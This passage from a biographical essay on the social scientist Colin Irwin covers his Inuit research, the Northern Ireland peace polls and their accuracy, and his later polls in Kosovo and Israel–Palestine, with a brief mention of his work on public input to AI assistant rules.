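# Colin Irwin: from social anthropology to peace polls and AI policy

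## Training and early research in the Arctic and Belfast

Colin Irwin is a British social scientist who holds a research fellowship in politics at the University of Liverpool. He is known for peace polls: opinion surveys in a conflict for which the opposing parties help to draft the questions and agree to them, and whose results the researchers publish in full. He ran such polls in Northern Ireland in the 1990s, alongside the negotiations that ended in the Belfast Agreement of 1998, and has since taken the method to conflicts from the Balkans to Sri Lanka. (The music journalist Colin Irwin, who died in 2022, was a different person.)

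Irwin's name also appears on a 2023 study that drafted rules for AI assistants from the views of the American public. The study is connected to his peace polls mostly by method. A peace poll looks for proposals that people on opposing sides can accept, and a company deciding how its AI system should behave also faces a public that disagrees. Irwin came to work with AI through the United Nations, which asked him to help it use the technology in polling, as he recalls in Sanity Check's *#80* (2024), a Swedish podcast episode. There he describes working with the technology of Remesh, whose online platform lets large groups answer open questions and vote on each other's answers, and later with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

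### Degrees and Arctic fieldwork

Before his academic career, Irwin taught diving in the Red Sea in 1968, then sailed the Northwest Passage and crossed Arctic North America by dog team, according to *Colin Irwin*, a University of Kent profile page. He writes in *Lords of the Arctic* (1988), a report on Inuit society, that he moved to the Arctic in 1971. In 1981 he took a joint master's degree in anthropology, religious studies and philosophy at the University of Manitoba, with a thesis on Inuit ethics. He then earned a doctorate in social science at Syracuse University with research on how the Inuit developed a society without war. The University of Kent page dates the doctorate to 1984, while the bookseller Blackwell's gives 1985 in its synopsis of one of his books. Irwin says he finished the doctoral research in 1984, so Syracuse may have conferred the degree the following year.

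"Social anthropologist" describes Irwin in these years better than the names of his degrees do. Social anthropologists study how a society organises kinship, authority and belief, usually by living in it. Irwin did his research in the Keewatin region, on the western side of Hudson Bay, and by 1988 he was in the Department of Sociology and Social Anthropology at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia.

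Irwin summarised his doctoral argument for Sanity Check forty years later. The Inuit, he said, had no chiefs who could organise men for group violence, and their closest expression for war was "let us go and murder many people". They also had many ways of stopping a quarrel, which he attributed to the number of young men who died in hunting accidents, because a people with such losses could not bear the losses of a war as well.

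Irwin claims that traditional Inuit society was without war in the narrow sense that its killings did not grow into organised fighting between groups. In his account, elder relatives held authority. If an elder could not reconcile two people, they might settle the matter by a duel of songs, or by wrestling or boxing under strict rules. If that failed, murder and a family feud might follow. A community could bring a troublemaker into line through gossip and ridicule, by leaving him out when it shared food, by abandoning him and, as a last resort, by executing him. Most of the elderly Inuit with whom Irwin discussed the subject had welcomed the arrival of the police because it brought the murder rate down.

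### The 1988 report on the Inuit

Health and Welfare Canada, the federal health ministry, commissioned Irwin's 1988 report, *Lords of the Arctic: Wards of the State*, for a review of how Canada's population might change by 2025 and how that would affect the economy and society. The minister had announced the review in May 1986. The report dealt with the resettlement of the Inuit. Until the 1950s many Inuit lived in hunting camps of perhaps 25 people. Epidemics of polio and tuberculosis, a nickel mine at Rankin Inlet and official promises of health care, free housing, welfare and schooling then brought them into permanent villages. Remie, in *Nunavut*, a history of the Inuit land claim, writes more bluntly that the government forced them to move. By the 1980s a generation had grown up that had never lived on the land.

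Irwin interviewed people face to face in two villages whose councils had given him permission. He didn't mail questionnaires because few people return them, and in the Arctic those who did would have been unrepresentative. Many older people read only Inuktitut, the Inuit language, and people with jobs and schooling were the most likely to reply. He completed about 100 interviews in Chesterfield Inlet, a village of about 294 people, at the end of 1987, and 383 in Rankin Inlet, population about 1,374, in the spring of 1988. The Rankin Inlet figure includes 42 senior high school pupils, who came from all over the region. Some villagers refused to take part because they expected one more report that would be ignored.

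He found that the economy kept people from doing what they were good at. Hunting still mattered in Chesterfield Inlet, where 88% of the Inuit had eaten Inuit meat or fish the day before. But a fully equipped hunter with a snowmobile spent about $10,000 a year. People with jobs had little time to hunt, and people without jobs could not afford to. Welfare rules made things worse. Some officials insisted that recipients be in the village on "welfare day", when hunters needed to be away, and a person who took a minimum-wage job could end up poorer because their rent rose and they had to pay a babysitter.

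Irwin argued from workforce numbers that Inuit unemployment would last. Over the next twenty years, the Inuit workforce would grow by far more than the total number of white people then working in the Arctic, so even if Inuit took over every skilled post held by white southerners, more Inuit would be out of work than before. To match employment in the rest of Canada, the number of jobs would have to quadruple, with no skilled workers arriving from the south to fill them.

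The schools were not preparing people even for the jobs that existed. Drawing on a 1985 demographic study, Irwin reported that 15% of Inuit in the Northwest Territories had graduated from high school, compared with 52% of all Canadians, and that 1% had attended university, compared with 16%. He distrusted the apparent improvement among younger people because schools moved pupils up a grade whether or not they had learned the work. Inuit entering adult education in the Keewatin tested on average 2.4 grades below the grade they had reached at school. One newly married man had left school in grade 8 and needed grade 10 for a government job. He tested at grade 4, gave up and went on welfare.

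The schools had not passed on Inuit culture either. The Inuktitut curriculum stopped at grade 4, and many young men could not build an igloo. Inuit leaders who had attended the older residential mission schools told Irwin that they had received a better education there. Those schools had taken children from their families for the winter and forbidden them to speak Inuktitut, so the comparison mainly shows how badly the new schools were doing. Meanwhile, the children of white officials went south to university and returned to professional jobs. Irwin called the outcome "structural racism" and expected it to lead to social discord.

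From all this, Irwin forecast that if current trends continued, most Inuit in the Arctic in 2025 would be "second generation wards of the state", living in "Arctic ghettos" with rising crime. The prediction about crime has the weakest support because it relies on a graph of recorded offences against settlement size across the Northwest Territories, and large settlements differ from small ones in more than size. Irwin stated at the outset that the whole forecast assumed government policy would not change, and he added that this assumption would "inevitably" prove false. He intended the projection as a benchmark against which people could plan something better. The creation of a new Inuit-majority territory in 1999 was the kind of policy change he had set aside, so conditions in the Arctic today cannot simply confirm or refute the forecast.

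One finding from Irwin's Arctic research is relevant to his later career. When he asked people in Chesterfield Inlet whether they wanted to return to life on the land, hardly anyone did, and the reason he heard was the low price of furs. In Rankin Inlet he reworded the question to suggest a fur subsidy and some help with the move, and many said they would prefer to live in an outpost camp. The two villages differed, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Still, people who reject a bare proposal may accept it once they know the terms, and a survey that leaves out the terms will not show this.

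His main recommendation, based on the same reasoning, was that anyone out of school and out of work should be able to earn the minimum wage in community service, or receive the same amount as a training allowance or as support for hunting. He estimated the cost at about $520,000 a year for Chesterfield Inlet and $30 million for the whole eastern Arctic, before savings on welfare, and asked the federal government to pay for a pilot.

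In 1989 the journal *Northern Perspectives* printed a shortened version of the report in *Lords of the Arctic*, with responses on behalf of the government of the Northwest Territories and the Tungavik Federation of Nunavut, which was negotiating the Inuit land claim, and Irwin's answer to both. The Scott Polar Research Institute's catalogue lists the shortened version as Irwin and Malone (1989). The territorial government had good reason to respond, because Irwin had called its failure to monitor school standards "an act of negligence" and suggested that its education department avoided testing out of self-interest.

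### Did the report lead to Nunavut?

According to the University of Kent profile, this work "led to" a Royal Commission on Canada's Indigenous peoples and to the land-claim settlement that established Nunavut, the territory where the Inuit form the majority. The dates do not support the statement about Nunavut, because Irwin's report came out more than twelve years after the land-claim process began. Remie recounts that the national Inuit organisation filed its land claim, which already demanded a Nunavut territory, on 26 February 1976. It withdrew that version the same year after Inuit villages objected, and presented a new one in December 1977. Negotiators reached an agreement in principle in 1990, and the parties signed the final agreement in May 1993, after 17 years of talks.

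People at the time saw it that way too. In January 1989, Ogresko (1989) quoted the report's bleak forecast in the newspaper *Pacific Tribune* and described negotiations over land and self-government as continuing. A month later, the Keewatin Inuit Association (1989) passed a resolution noting that the Tungavik Federation had been negotiating "for a number of years" and that Inuit were losing patience. Irwin's own text is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim. He wrote that land claims were "not a feasible option at the present time" for social reform, because the federal government refused to discuss social questions in those talks, and he mentioned a Nunavut territory only as a possibility for later. According to Remie, the rewriting of Canada's constitution in the 1980s made self-government a subject for negotiation.

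The report's influence on the Royal Commission is harder to judge. The Canadian government appointed the commission in 1991, a year after an armed standoff with Mohawk protesters at Oka, Quebec, and the collapse of a constitutional accord that Indigenous leaders had opposed. Those events are enough to explain the appointment, though the report had drawn press coverage and official replies and may have added to the pressure. Irwin worked on the land claim for Inuit organisations, but the 1988 interviews were not a peace poll because no negotiating parties drafted the questions. Blackwell's synopsis differs from this account, stating that he developed peace polls to bring the people's views into the Nunavut negotiations.

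### Segregated schools in Northern Ireland

In 1989 Irwin moved to Queen's University Belfast on a Canadian government fellowship. Northern Ireland was then two decades into the Troubles, a conflict between unionists, mostly Protestant, who wanted the region to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, mostly Catholic, who wanted it to join the Republic of Ireland. The two communities largely lived apart, voted for different parties and sent their children to different schools.

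Irwin compared segregated education in Northern Ireland and Israel and asked what part integrated schools, which teach children of both communities together, might play in resolving a conflict. In an article for OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, he argues that segregation contributed to the violence and that political and religious leaders defended it because integration threatened their position. He cites polls from 1968 onward in which between 30% and 70% of people wanted integrated schools for their children, yet by the mid-1990s only 2% of children attended one. The wide range suggests that the results depended heavily on how pollsters worded the question, and parents who favour mixed schools in a survey may still choose the familiar school nearby. Even so, the lowest figure is fifteen times the share of children who attended an integrated school.

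Irwin took the polls, with signed affidavits from parents, to the United Nations. He brought complaints against the British government to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and in 1994 put the case to the Committee on the Rights of the Child in Geneva. His accounts of the outcome differ. In OpenGlobalRights he writes that the committee "ruled" that the UK should put more resources into integrated education, but according to the University of Kent profile, the complaints established children's right to attend such schools. The committee reviews how states carry out a treaty and makes recommendations, which governments can ignore. A recommendation to spend more was a success for an academic working alone, but it fell well short of an enforceable right to a school place. After this case, Irwin continued to use polls as evidence against leaders who claimed to speak for their communities.

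### What he took from the Inuit

In a podcast for The Conversation and, at more length, in Sanity Check, Irwin traces the design of peace polls to the Arctic. He describes a meeting during the land-claim process at which some 300 delegates from villages across the Arctic had to settle an important question. All but one, a man named Kalujak from Whale Cove, agreed. The meeting waited for him because the Inuit required everyone's consent on serious matters, and the next day he announced that he had changed his mind. Irwin concluded that a successful Inuit politician is someone who can listen to different points of view and bring people to a consensus. In Northern Ireland, he and his colleagues tried to build this into a questionnaire by including every side's position on an issue in the question and using a scale of answers that showed where compromise was possible.

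The parallel is imperfect, because a poll measures how many people would accept a proposal, and no peace poll has needed every respondent's consent. A poll also cannot win over someone who objects. Irwin supposes that somebody had dinner with Kalujak that evening. Such conversations are a large part of his own method, and he found online polling frustrating because it lacked them. He told Sanity Check that unless a researcher sits down with people on each side, those people will only repeat the party's message. In Belfast he often learned more from politicians' staff than from the politicians, because the staff were more willing to try out alternatives to the party line.

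## How the Northern Ireland peace polls worked

Most of the politicians Irwin dealt with in Belfast were taking part in the Stormont Talks, the multi-party negotiations that ended in the Belfast Agreement of 10 April 1998. According to CAIN, an online archive on the conflict, George Mitchell, a former US senator, chaired the Talks with a former Finnish prime minister and a Canadian general. Ten parties had won places at the Talks in a 1996 election. The largest were the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) and the nationalist SDLP. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) took a harder line than the UUP, and Sinn Féin was the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). For much of 1996 and 1997 the negotiators argued about procedure, above all whether Sinn Féin could join and when paramilitary groups had to give up their weapons (known as decommissioning).

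Any settlement would have to go to a referendum. A leader who signed a deal that his voters then rejected would probably have ended his career, so Irwin designed the polls to show the parties in advance how much compromise their voters would accept.

### Who paid and who wrote the questions

The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, an independent charity, paid for the polls. Funding from either the British or the Irish government would have undermined them. Irwin explained in *Public Opinion, Public Diplomacy and Peace Making* (2009) that republicans were suspicious of any British state involvement and that unionists did not want the Irish state to control the money.

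Irwin was less strict about this in 1997 than his later account suggests. That July, officials at the Northern Ireland Office, the British department that governed the region, were discussing whether to run their own poll. One of them, D. J. R. Hill, wrote in a memo attached to Wood's *A Public Opinion Poll?* (1997) that the academic behind the Rowntree polls had already asked the department to pay part of the cost of the next one. Hill thought that paying might be the easiest option, despite possible "doubts about the methodology", which he did not explain. Irwin credits Rowntree with funding the later polls too, so the department apparently did not contribute.

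The department already polled in secret. Wood, its head of information, told ministers that it bought space in a commercial survey so that nobody knew the government was asking. It asked about the public mood, such as whether violence was futile and whether politicians should compromise or stick to their principles. The answers helped the department plan its advertising but gave negotiators nothing they could write into an agreement. Irwin asked about specific policies and invited the parties to help write the questions.

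*How Public Opinion Polls Were Used in Support of the Northern Ireland Peace Process* (Irwin, 2001) describes how Irwin wrote to every party, and each assigned a negotiator to work with him. After a round of meetings about topics, methods and timing, he sent them all an outline questionnaire and a list of everyone's contacts so they could discuss it with each other. The parties asked for changes, he sent out a new draft with the changes marked, and the process repeated. Because the drafts did not attribute ideas to anyone, a party could try out a compromise without being identified with it.

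One of these drafts survives in the public records. In February 1997, Irwin told the parties in *Public Opinion and the Northern Ireland "Talks"* (Irwin, 1997) that his "blank sheet of paper" had become a long list of questions after he had spoken to all ten of them. The draft offered four answers on when parties linked to paramilitaries should enter the Talks: at once, after a ceasefire, after a ceasefire and further conditions, or never. Sinn Féin was still excluded from the Talks, but its contact, Jim Gibney, received the same draft as Ian Paisley Jr of the DUP. Irwin also sent it to officials in Belfast and Dublin and asked everyone which questions mattered most.

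Once the questionnaire was nearly final, interviewers tested it on members of the public to check that it was clear and not too long. The parties could ask for last changes and say which questions might wait for a later poll. The researchers then made the final edits. From that point no party could interfere with the interviews, analysis or publication, though all received the full statistics and could criticise the findings. Without this cut-off, a party that expected a bad result could have stopped the poll. Irwin advises researchers to keep control of the funding for the same reason. The interviews usually took several weeks, and the drafting often took several months.

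Market Research Northern Ireland interviewed about 1,000 people face to face for each poll, and each poll had more than 100 questions or options on average. In *It's the Agreement, stupid* (The Irish Times, 2001), Irwin estimated that eight polls had produced nearly a million answers, "one for almost every person with a right to vote". But a poll's accuracy depends on the number of people in it, and a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. The *Belfast Telegraph* published the results, and Irwin released all of them, a practice that later became one of his three principles for peace polls.

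The procedure was fair to the parties, but Irwin wanted an agreement and said so openly in his practical advice. He recommended asking "cold shower" questions when parties must make a deal or lose it, and having neutral parties criticise questions that someone has put in to produce an unhelpful result. He also wrote some simple yes-or-no questions to get a headline. One was "Do you want the Belfast Agreement to work?", and the poll made the front page in 1999 because 93% said yes.

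### The five-point scale and sufficient consensus

In the February 1997 draft, people were to mark their first and second choices and anything they found unacceptable. By December 1997 Irwin and the parties had worked out a five-point scale with agreed definitions, which interviewers presented before the questions.

| Answer | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Essential | A necessary part of a lasting settlement, to go ahead under any circumstances |
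| Desirable | Not essential, but this option or something very similar is a good idea and should go ahead |
| Acceptable | Not the respondent's choice, but something he or she could certainly live with |
| Tolerable | Not what the respondent wants, but something to put up with as part of a lasting settlement |
| Unacceptable | Out of the question under any circumstances, even as part of a lasting settlement |

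Ordinary opinion scales run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with as many negative answers as positive ones. On the peace polls' scale, only "Unacceptable" is a refusal. "Tolerable" matters most to a negotiator because it identifies people who dislike a proposal but would not wreck a settlement over it. A unionist, for example, might put up with a cross-border institution that they would never campaign for.

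Irwin analysed the answers by adapting the Talks' voting rule, sufficient consensus, which required a settlement to have the support of a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. In the polls, an option was a potential winner if more than half of Protestants and more than half of Catholics rated it at least tolerable. If more than half of either community called it unacceptable, the negotiators might have to drop it or trade it for something the other side found equally hard to accept.

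Some invented figures show why this differs from ordinary majority rule. Suppose Protestants are 55% of the population and Catholics 45%, and that 45% of Protestants and 90% of Catholics find an option at least tolerable. Overall support is 0.55 × 45 + 0.45 × 90, or about 65%. The option would win a referendum comfortably, and yet it fails the test because most Protestants reject it. Now suppose another option is tolerable to 52% of Protestants and 55% of Catholics. It has only about 53% overall, and it passes. (The 2023 study on AI assistants uses a related measure, bridging agreement, which scores an answer by the group that likes it least.)

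Religion is only a proxy for political allegiance here. *Analysis of Voting in the May 22 Referrendum*, a page on a personal website, reports that 32% of Catholics said they were unionist in a March 1998 survey by Queen's University and the firm that did Irwin's fieldwork. If that is right, a majority of Catholics was not quite the same as a majority of nationalists.

The test can also make a proposal look safer than it is. In the ninth poll, reported in *Devolution and the State of the Northern Ireland Peace Process* (Irwin 2003), only 16% of the whole sample and 29% of Protestants called full implementation of the Belfast Agreement unacceptable, so it passed easily. But 64% of Protestants said they would vote against the Agreement if the referendum were held again. Some of them may have disliked the deal but wanted all of it carried out, including disarmament. Even so, people can tolerate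 a proposal in an interview and still vote against it, so a party leader who looked only at the scale would have badly misjudged his voters' support for the Agreement.

In other questions, people ranked the causes of the conflict. Irwin reports that 87% of Protestants considered IRA violence a very significant cause, while Catholics put inequality and discrimination first, with 71% considering it very significant. The failure to provide a police service acceptable to all was very significant for 62% of Catholics and 9% of Protestants. A Protestant negotiator who knew only his own community would have had little idea how much policing mattered to Catholics.

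### Five polls before the Agreement

| Poll | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 1996 | Housing, schools, parades, policing and other public policy |
| 2 | March 1997 | Who could join the Talks and on what conditions |
| 3 | September 1997 | Whether unionists should stay in the Talks |
| 4 | December 1997 | The separate parts of a settlement |
| 5 | March 1998 | A whole settlement |
| 6 | February 1999 | Carrying out the Agreement |
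| 7 | October 1999 | Mitchell's review of the deadlock |
| 8 | May 2000 | New proposals on paramilitary weapons |
| 9 | January–February 2003 | Support for the Agreement and devolved government |

Accounts written after 2003 count nine polls, eight of them drafted with the parties. Irwin's 2001 paper counts eight polls, seven of them drafted with the parties, because the ninth had not yet taken place. The first poll was pure research. It showed the parties that the method worked and that the researchers were independent, and the parties elected to the Talks then agreed to take part.

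In the second poll, 94% supported the principle of a negotiated settlement, and people generally wanted all the parties in the Talks with few preconditions. Irwin notes that the new Labour government admitted Sinn Féin to them after the poll, but the IRA's renewal of its ceasefire in July 1997 explains that decision better than any poll.

Sinn Féin's arrival drove out the DUP and the small UK Unionist Party. The UUP, without which the Talks would have collapsed, said it would consult its grass roots. The third poll appeared at that moment. McKenna, Lynn and Melaugh, in *Polls of Opinion and Attitude in Northern Ireland, 1973-2004*, list its results beside those of a rival firm, Ulster Marketing Surveys:

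| Supporters who wanted their party to stay in the Talks | Irwin's poll | Ulster Marketing Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| UUP | 93% | 65% |
| DUP | 76% | 44% |

The rival firm apparently reminded people that Sinn Féin might be there, which would explain much of the gap between the two polls. Among DUP supporters, that gap was the difference between a large majority and a minority. The UUP stayed. Both polls found that its supporters wanted this, so its leaders would have received much the same message without Irwin's.

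The fourth poll went further by asking about the content of a settlement while the official Talks were still stuck on procedure. It covered a new assembly, north–south institutions, police reform and human rights, among other things. Many questions came with long explanations. One on human rights listed the main rights in the European Convention before asking whether the Convention should become part of Northern Ireland's law. The *Belfast Telegraph* published the results over several days in January 1998. Irwin writes that the effort succeeded and that most parties then began to negotiate in earnest, except for Sinn Féin, which rejected a regional assembly. But the British and Irish governments put forward their own outline of a settlement on 12 January, in the middle of the newspaper series, and that must have influenced the parties at least as much as the poll did.

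By March 1998 seven parties were still negotiating actively, and they agreed on a package for the fifth poll. The questionnaire also included the alternatives that the DUP, the UK Unionists and Sinn Féin preferred. Irwin tested the package as a whole because people will accept an unwelcome item if they get something for it. The alternatives did not attract support across the two communities, while 77% of people said they would vote for the package. The results came out on 31 March and 1 April, ten days before the Agreement.

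According to the published summary of *The People's Peace Process* (Irwin, 1999), an article in *Security Dialogue*, the settlement people found acceptable was close to the one the parties reached. The similarity is less surprising because the same parties helped to write both.

### How accurate was the fifth poll?

On 22 May 1998, 71.1% voted Yes on a turnout of 81.1%, according to ARK's *The 1998 Referendums*. In 2024 Irwin told The Conversation that his last poll before the deal had been accurate "within one percentage point", but the 77% he gave in The Irish Times was six points too high, about twice the margin of error.

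The poll's figures for each community were less accurate. In the poll, 74% of Protestants and 81% of Catholics said they would vote Yes. Nobody counted the votes by religion, but *Analysis of Voting in the May 22 Referrendum* estimates that 57% of Protestants and 93% of Catholics voted Yes. When Irwin's interviewers asked people in 2003, 53% and 90% recalled doing so. The poll therefore overstated Protestant support by roughly 20 points and understated Catholic support by about ten, and the two errors partly cancelled out. It still correctly showed that the deal could win majorities in both communities, which was what the parties most needed to know.

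The claim of one percentage point may come from the 2003 poll, in which 71% said they had voted Yes in 1998. Irwin called the result "spot on". The match is a good sign that the 2003 sample resembled the electorate, but the poll was taken five years after the vote, so it was not a forecast. A newspaper poll did forecast the result in the final week of the campaign, when The Irish Times' *Vote in Northern Ireland of 65%-70% in favour of agreement still possible* reported 71% support among people who had made up their minds.

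A six-point miss was quite respectable for March, when there was no final text to vote on. Support among decided voters then swung between 84% just after the Agreement and about 67% in early May. The parties signed six weeks before the referendum, so no match with its result could have reassured them. This weakens Irwin's claim, made to The Conversation, that the parties knew how accurate his polls were and so knew that signing would not be "political suicide". If they trusted the March poll, it must have been because they had helped to write it or had found the earlier ones believable.

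### Four polls after the Agreement

The Agreement created an assembly and a power-sharing executive, but the UUP refused to sit in the executive with Sinn Féin before the IRA disarmed. Irwin drafted the sixth poll, which produced the 93% headline in March 1999, with Sinn Féin and the Progressive Unionist Party, which had ties to a loyalist paramilitary group. But in another poll published that February, also listed by McKenna and colleagues, 85% of Protestants opposed seating Sinn Féin unless the IRA started to disarm first. People who wanted the Agreement to work could still disagree about disarmament, the issue holding it up, and that summer's negotiations failed.

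Mitchell came back to review the deadlock, and the seventh poll supported his review. Four days before publication began, Irwin (1999) sent the main results to the parties that backed the Agreement in a letter, *The Mitchell Review*. He told them that Protestant support had "slipped a bit" but was still strong, and that people would support "almost any solution" that made the review a success. But only 49% of Protestants said they would vote for the Agreement again, which was a failure by the sufficient-consensus rule. Irwin relied on the softer question of whether people wanted the Agreement to work, to which 72% of Protestants still said yes. He reports that the UUP now took the polls seriously. The parties agreed on a step-by-step plan that put the executive in office.

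The British government suspended the executive in February 2000. In May the IRA offered to put its weapons "beyond use", and in the eighth poll Protestant support for the Agreement rose to 55%. The UUP's ruling council then voted to return to government. In a BBC poll from early May, listed by McKenna and colleagues, unionists were almost evenly divided on whether the party should go back.

By the ninth poll, in early 2003, the executive had collapsed again. Support for the Agreement was down to 62%, with 90% of Catholics and 36% of Protestants in favour. Irwin called this an all-time low, although his own table shows 61% for November 2002; it was Protestant support that was at a record low. Trust in the governments and parties behind the Agreement had fallen further. On average, 37% of Protestants had at least a little trust in each of them in 1999, and 17% did in 2003. Among Catholics the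 average fell from 48% to 34%. Protestants were split almost evenly between wanting devolved government and wanting direct rule from London.

In the ninth poll, in 2003, 43% of respondents thought an executive led by the UUP and the SDLP would bring the most stability, and only 2% chose the DUP and Sinn Féin. Yet in 2007 the DUP and Sinn Féin formed the government that restored devolution. Respondents could say what they would put up with, but could not predict which enemies would be able to work together.

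### Did the polls help to bring about the Agreement?

The strongest testimony for the polls comes from Mitchell, who chaired the negotiations and saw the parties every day. In an endorsement that the publisher prints for *The People's Peace Process in Northern Ireland* (2002), Irwin's fullest record of the work, Mitchell writes that the method "contributed significantly to the successful outcome of our efforts", meaning both the Talks and his later review. His opinion deserves weight, but people write endorsements to recommend a book, and this one gives no example of a decision that a poll changed.

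Government records show that officials read the polls. On 3 April 1998, a week before the Agreement, Maccabe (1998) reviewed recent surveys, including Irwin's, in *Public Opinion*, a confidential memo for the Secretary of State. He was much less confident than Irwin. He put unionist support for a settlement at 36%, described most unionists as very nervous, and warned that Northern Ireland's elections "often confound the pollsters". He cited Irwin's finding that 76% of DUP supporters would vote No if their party opposed the deal.

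Maccabe also reported that people in focus groups did not understand basic terms such as "devolution". Irwin had advised researchers not to be put off by complexity because people living with a conflict often understand it very well. Both may be right, since a long poll question can explain a proposal that hardly anyone could have described unprompted. Voters in a referendum campaign don't get that explanation, which is another reason the 77% was not a reliable forecast of votes.

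In the book's *Introduction* (2002), Irwin credits the peace to the two governments' persistence, the paramilitaries' determination to end the war, Labour's large majority, the American president and Mitchell's skill. He does not say that the polls made it. In the *Conclusion* (2002), he admits that his 2001 articles on the polls made no headway, because the parties were competing for votes and blaming each other. The polls seem to have been useful when party leaders already wanted a deal and needed to know whether they could survive it.

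Few outsiders have assessed the polls. Walter Kemp of the International Peace Institute, who reviewed a later book of Irwin's for The Global Observatory, thought that Northern Ireland made a strong case for the method, but he relied on Irwin's account of the history. In *Who voted for peace?*, a study of the referendum vote, Hayes and McAllister attribute the opening for a settlement to republicans beginning to doubt that their military campaign was working. That explains why a settlement could be negotiated, but the polls may still have helped afterwards. The UUP's negotiators, who had the most to fear from their own voters when they signed, are the people who could say how much the polls helped.

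## Peace polls in other conflicts

Irwin began to take peace polls abroad while he was still in Belfast. After the Belfast Agreement, Atlantic Philanthropies, a private foundation, gave him a two-year grant to try the method elsewhere, and he started with feasibility studies in Israel, Palestine and Cyprus. According to the University of Kent profile, he then ran polls in the Balkans, in Macedonia (2002), Bosnia and Herzegovina (2004), and Serbia and Kosovo (2005), followed by polls of British Muslims (2006) and in Kashmir (2007), Syria (2014) and Cyprus (2016–17). He also polled in Sri Lanka, starting in 2008 (the profile gives 2009–10), and in Israel and Palestine, where the interviews took place in February 2009 (the profile gives 2008).

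In 2001 he was at the Institute of Irish Studies at Queen's, and in October 2005 he was still there as a visiting research fellow, according to the local news site 4NI's *NI academic carries out Serb/Kosovo 'peace poll'* (2005). By August 2008 he was at the University of Liverpool's Institute of Irish Studies, where he was a senior research fellow in June 2009. He had moved to Liverpool's Department of Politics by 2023.

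Irwin recalls that no major agency would fund the work abroad during George W. Bush's presidency, so the Balkan polls relied on a small organisation in Thessaloniki, the Centre for Democracy and Reconciliation in Southeast Europe. The British, Canadian and Norwegian governments later paid for some of the work, although in Belfast he had thought government money would undermine a poll.

### Serbia and Kosovo, 2005

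Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia that the United Nations had run since NATO's intervention in 1999. Talks on its future were about to begin under Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland. Irwin spent more than a month travelling in Serbia and Kosovo to develop questions for a peace poll, and interviewers put them to 1,200 people in each. According to Rasmussen (2006), in *Kosovos status*, a brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies, politicians, journalists, academics, civil servants and business people helped write the questionnaire. The poll's results were reported separately for Kosovo Albanians, Kosovo Serbs, Serbs who had fled Kosovo and the population of Serbia.

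The two sides were predictably far apart on sovereignty. Walter Kemp's review for the Global Observatory reports that 96% of Kosovo Albanians found integration into Serbia unacceptable, and 97% of Kosovo Serbs opposed a union with Albania. But more than 80% of the Albanians and more than 70% of the Serbs said they would stay in Kosovo or return to it, whatever its constitution, if they felt completely safe, could choose their citizenship and had no fear of discrimination. Those conditions covered most of what they were afraid of losing. The answers suggest that many cared more about safety than about borders, but no negotiator in 2005 could have promised them safety.

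Rasmussen looked for proposals that met the least resistance. The best candidate was for Kosovo to become an EU protectorate or member, with special rights for the Kosovo Serbs or some separation between the communities, though he admitted that support even for this was far from clear. The two communities agreed more firmly on smaller matters. Both worried about weak courts and organised crime, wanted NATO troops to stay as long as necessary and rejected secret negotiations. Neither wanted mixed schools, which Irwin had campaigned for in Northern Ireland.

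Irwin presented the findings in Belgrade and Pristina in October 2005, but the talks did not produce a compromise. In February 2007 the American polling company Gallup asked people in Kosovo to choose between full independence, remaining a Serbian province and three compromises. Almost all the Albanians chose full independence. This doesn't contradict Irwin's survey, which asked what people could tolerate rather than which outcome they preferred. But the Albanians had little reason to accept a compromise. Gallup noted that year that the United States and most European countries favoured independence, while Russia was refusing to let the UN grant it. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and Serbia rejected the declaration.

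### From practice to rules

In 2007 the British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, gave Irwin a grant of £7,071. He used it to visit places with unresolved conflicts and the organisations that dealt with them. He met officials from both halves of Cyprus, legal advisers to the Palestinian negotiators and political leaders in Kashmir, and he spoke at that year's Oslo Forum, an annual meeting of mediators. After he gave a talk at the UN's Department of Political Affairs in New York, the department invited him to help draft guidance notes on using opinion polls in peacemaking. The notes contain three principles:

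1. The opposing parties should write the questions together and approve every one.
2. Interviewers should put the full questionnaire to every community in the conflict.
3. The researchers should publish everything they find.

Irwin turned to Donald T. Campbell, an American social scientist who wrote about evaluating public programmes, for a theory behind these rules. He extended Campbell's principles to polling by involving "adversarial stakeholders", people with opposing interests in the result, in designing the research and interpreting its findings. Opponents will look hard for bias in each other's questions, and once they have agreed on the wording, they find it harder to dismiss an answer they dislike.

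Irwin illustrates this in Sanity Check with a story about Ian Paisley, the leader of the DUP. When Paisley told the Stormont Talks that his people could not accept a proposal, George Mitchell replied that, according to the polls, they thought it was quite a good idea. Paisley said it was the wrong question, and Mitchell pointed out that the parties had agreed on it. If the exchange happened at the Talks, it must have been before September 1997, when the DUP left them. Paisley still opposed the Agreement, so his party's role in wording the question removed an excuse but did not change his position.

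The second principle is needed because a poll of one side shows only what that side would like. The third prevents a sponsor from publishing only the results that suit it. Irwin took the same ideas to the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, which decided to set international standards for peace polls. These were still a working draft in June 2009. WAPOR's Asia Pacific branch gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2023.

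Irwin's view of the United Nations became less hopeful. In *The Public as Peacemaker*, Irwin (2016) credited the UN with thoroughly reviewing how its peacekeeping operations listened to local people and with making growing use of peace polls. By 2024 he was complaining to Sanity Check that the UN did very good polling in conflicts but did not publish it. He explained that the Security Council must renew missions, and any of its five permanent members can veto renewal if the results offend it. The UN therefore cannot follow his third principle.

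### Israel and Palestine, 2009

The Israeli and Palestinian poll was the most prominent test of these rules. Irwin told Sanity Check that he met President Shimon Peres, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert and Hamas, the Islamist movement that controlled Gaza, and that all were content for the poll to go ahead. According to The Conversation, only Benjamin Netanyahu, who became prime minister after the February 2009 election, would not meet him.

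OneVoice, an organisation that campaigns for a two-state agreement, commissioned the poll. Researchers developed the questions in November and December 2008, just before a war in Gaza, according to ISRAEL21c's *In the search for peace, include the people* (2009). Two local firms then interviewed 500 Israelis and 600 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The samples were only about half the size of those in Northern Ireland. *Poll shows public endorsement of two-state solution in Middle East*, in the Irish magazine Magill, attributes this to a lack of international support and adds that Irwin worked without pay.

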